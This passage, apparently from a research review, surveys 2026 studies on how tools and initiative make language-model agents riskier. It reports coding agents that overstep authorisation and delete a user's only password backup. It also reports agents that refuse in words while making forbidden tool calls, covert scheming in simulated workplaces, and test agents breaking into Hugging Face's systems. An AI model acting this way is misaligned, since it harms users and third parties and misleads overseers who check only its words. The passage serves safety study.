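| GPT-5.6-Luna | −2 to +18 | +18 to +56 |
| GPT-6-Luna | −2 to 0 | +6 to +28 |

No harness made GPT-6-Luna, the newest of the four models, give more harmful answers to plain requests, but the automated attacker still did better against it once it was part of an agent. With 50 requests, each one changes the rate by 2 percentage points, so small changes mean little. A language model judged the answers, and chemists did not check whether they would work. Harnesses also differed greatly. STELLA never increased harmful answers to plain requests, while DrugAgent raised GPT-5.2's rate from 2% to 72%.

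Arnold Cartagena and Ariane Teixeira's *Mind the Gap* (2026), which is unrelated to the regulatory comparison of the same name, tested six leading models as agents. All six sometimes refused a request in words while making the forbidden tool call in the same run. This still happened 219 times when the instructions stressed safety. A safety test that checks only the text will therefore miss some harmful actions. The study compared what an agent wrote with what it did, so it doesn't show how the same model would behave as a chatbot.

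### Tools or initiative

These experiments changed two things associated with agency, the tools that let a model act and the initiative to use them. Most of the measured effect comes from the tools. The models that Gupta and colleagues tested had no memory or planning software, so they could show little pro-activeness, but they still took forbidden actions. Rodríguez and colleagues found that tools alone reduced refusals, while the agent role alone did not.

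Pan and colleagues traced the effect to the rigid, code-like format in which developers usually describe tools to a model. They measured how clearly a model's internal activity separated harmful requests from harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Llama scored 0.927 in chat and 0.740 with tools. Rewriting the tool descriptions as ordinary text raised the score to 0.885, while keeping the format but replacing the words with nonsense left it low, at 0.776. They suggest that training has taught models to associate this format with taking action.

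If they are right, some of the extra danger is a side effect of training that developers could fix without making the system less of an agent. Pan and colleagues tried having the model judge a request using the plain-text descriptions before acting with the usual ones. Across four models, this raised the average refusal rate from 23.8% to 70.6%. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) also supports this view, reporting that models which process images refuse dangerous requests less reliably when they use tools, although a tool may only zoom in on a picture, which gives the model no new power over the outside world.

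The ordinary reason why tools matter is reach. Count every chat request that Qwen3-14B didn't refuse as a harmful answer, and suppose that one in ten harmful answers leads somebody to do harm, while every forbidden tool call does harm directly. Out of 100 harmful requests:

as a chatbot: 24.7 answers × 0.1 ≈ 2.5 harmful outcomes

with tools: 54.4 forbidden calls × 1 ≈ 54 harmful outcomes

The agent does about 22 times as much harm. A factor of 2.2 comes from the model's greater willingness to comply, and a factor of 10 comes from removing the person who would have had to act on the answer. The factor of 10 rests on an invented figure, that one person in ten would have acted, but this part of the increase has nothing to do with initiative whatever the figure is.

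Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, tested initiative by giving programming agents harmless tasks and counting how often they did something the user hadn't authorised. In one task, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains two pieces of rubbish, some project files and the only backup of a set of passwords. Three of the four agent products deleted the backup, which is almost the failure that Weld and Etzioni imagined in 1994.

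Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in one product and 27.7% in another. All four products tested let a model run commands and change files. Rates were lowest in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. This is the nearest thing to a test of initiative with the tools held roughly constant, and it suggests that how freely an agent continues without asking matters a good deal. The products also differ in other ways, so the pause may not explain the whole gap. In Claude Code, another of the products, the rate was 0.0% when the request stated what the user permitted and 17.1% when the researchers removed that statement.

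So R has real support for language models. Connecting a model to tools usually makes it more likely to carry out a harmful request, and letting it continue without asking seems to make it more likely to go beyond a harmless one. The size of the effect varies from almost nothing to 84 points, and developers can reduce it. But R doesn't hold for every kind of agency. Knight's router and MCAS did their damage when they had lost accurate feedback about their own effects, and that feedback had made them safer as well as more like agents.

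The evidence on loss of control is thinner, because a model that obeys a harmful request is still doing what someone asked. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) varied several factors in simulated workplaces and found that an explicit long-term goal did the most to produce covert misconduct, though it kept only scenarios in which at least one model had already misbehaved. This fits Bengio and colleagues' emphasis on lasting goals. Outside simulations, agents that met the classic criteria proved seriously dangerous in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to an August investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It is unclear how much of the danger came from the agents' tools, skill or persistence, because nobody ran the same model against the same target with one of these removed.
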